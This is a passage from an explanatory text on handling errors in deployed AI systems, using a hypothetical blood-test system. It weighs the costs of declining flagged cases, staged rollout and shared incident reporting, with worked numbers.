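Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the alternative. Suppose again that an error costs £1,000, and that a second method, which is always right, costs £50 per patient. Declining a group of patients saves money if System B's error rate in that group is above 5%, and loses money if it is below. In this example the rate is exactly 5%, so the laboratory breaks even. It would save money if the warning sign picked out a group with a higher error rate.

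Declining prevents errors wherever the warning works, including when the stakes are high or a run of errors would otherwise follow. It doesn't help when the condition also disables the warning, as glare did with Tesla's cameras. The burden can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If the second method takes a week, patients with jaundice will regularly wait a week for results that other patients get the same day.

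### Gradual release

A company that plans to use System B on a million patients can expect 10,000 errors. If it starts with 10,000 patients, it can expect about 100. If it then notices the errors and stops, it prevents the other 9,900. Gradual release limits how many people a hidden condition can harm before anyone reacts, though it does not lower the error rate.

A gradual release limits harm only if the company learns about errors before it expands. The British bank in Hand's study had to wait two years to find out whether customers repaid their loans, so a new lending rule that reached every branch within six months would have been in use everywhere long before the bank knew how the first loans turned out. The early users must also resemble the later ones. If the first hospitals have no liver clinics, or the first cars drive only in summer, errors specific to liver patients or winter driving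 will appear only after the company has gained confidence in the system. Choosing the first hospitals at random makes this less likely, provided there are enough of them.

Delay does harm when the new system is better than the old one. If the old blood test is wrong 3% of the time, every 100,000 patients who wait for System B will get about 2,000 more wrong results than they would have with System B. Delay is easier to justify when errors are irreversible or when the company can't quickly withdraw the system.

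### Incident reporting

One hospital may see too few errors to find a pattern. If it uses System B 1,000 times a year and notices one error in five, it will take about five years to collect ten error reports. A hundred such hospitals that share their reports will have ten in less than three weeks. Sharing can therefore reveal a hidden condition sooner, but it doesn't help the patients whose results are in the first reports.

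Finding hidden conditions through error reports takes staff time and depends on people noticing errors and being willing to report them. The reports must also describe the circumstances. A hundred reports containing only the words "wrong result" would not help the hospitals trace the errors to bilirubin.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from error reports, however detailed, without also counting the uses that went well. Pan and colleagues point out that companies rarely record how much people use their AI systems. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, a case that shows one way such systems can fail but not how often it happens. They use such accounts to classify causes, not to calculate rates. Missing usage counts can also mislead people searching for the conditions that cause errors. If eight of ten reported errors involve patients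 over 70, age may seem to be the cause, but the pattern isn't evidence of that if 80% of all the tests were on patients over 70.
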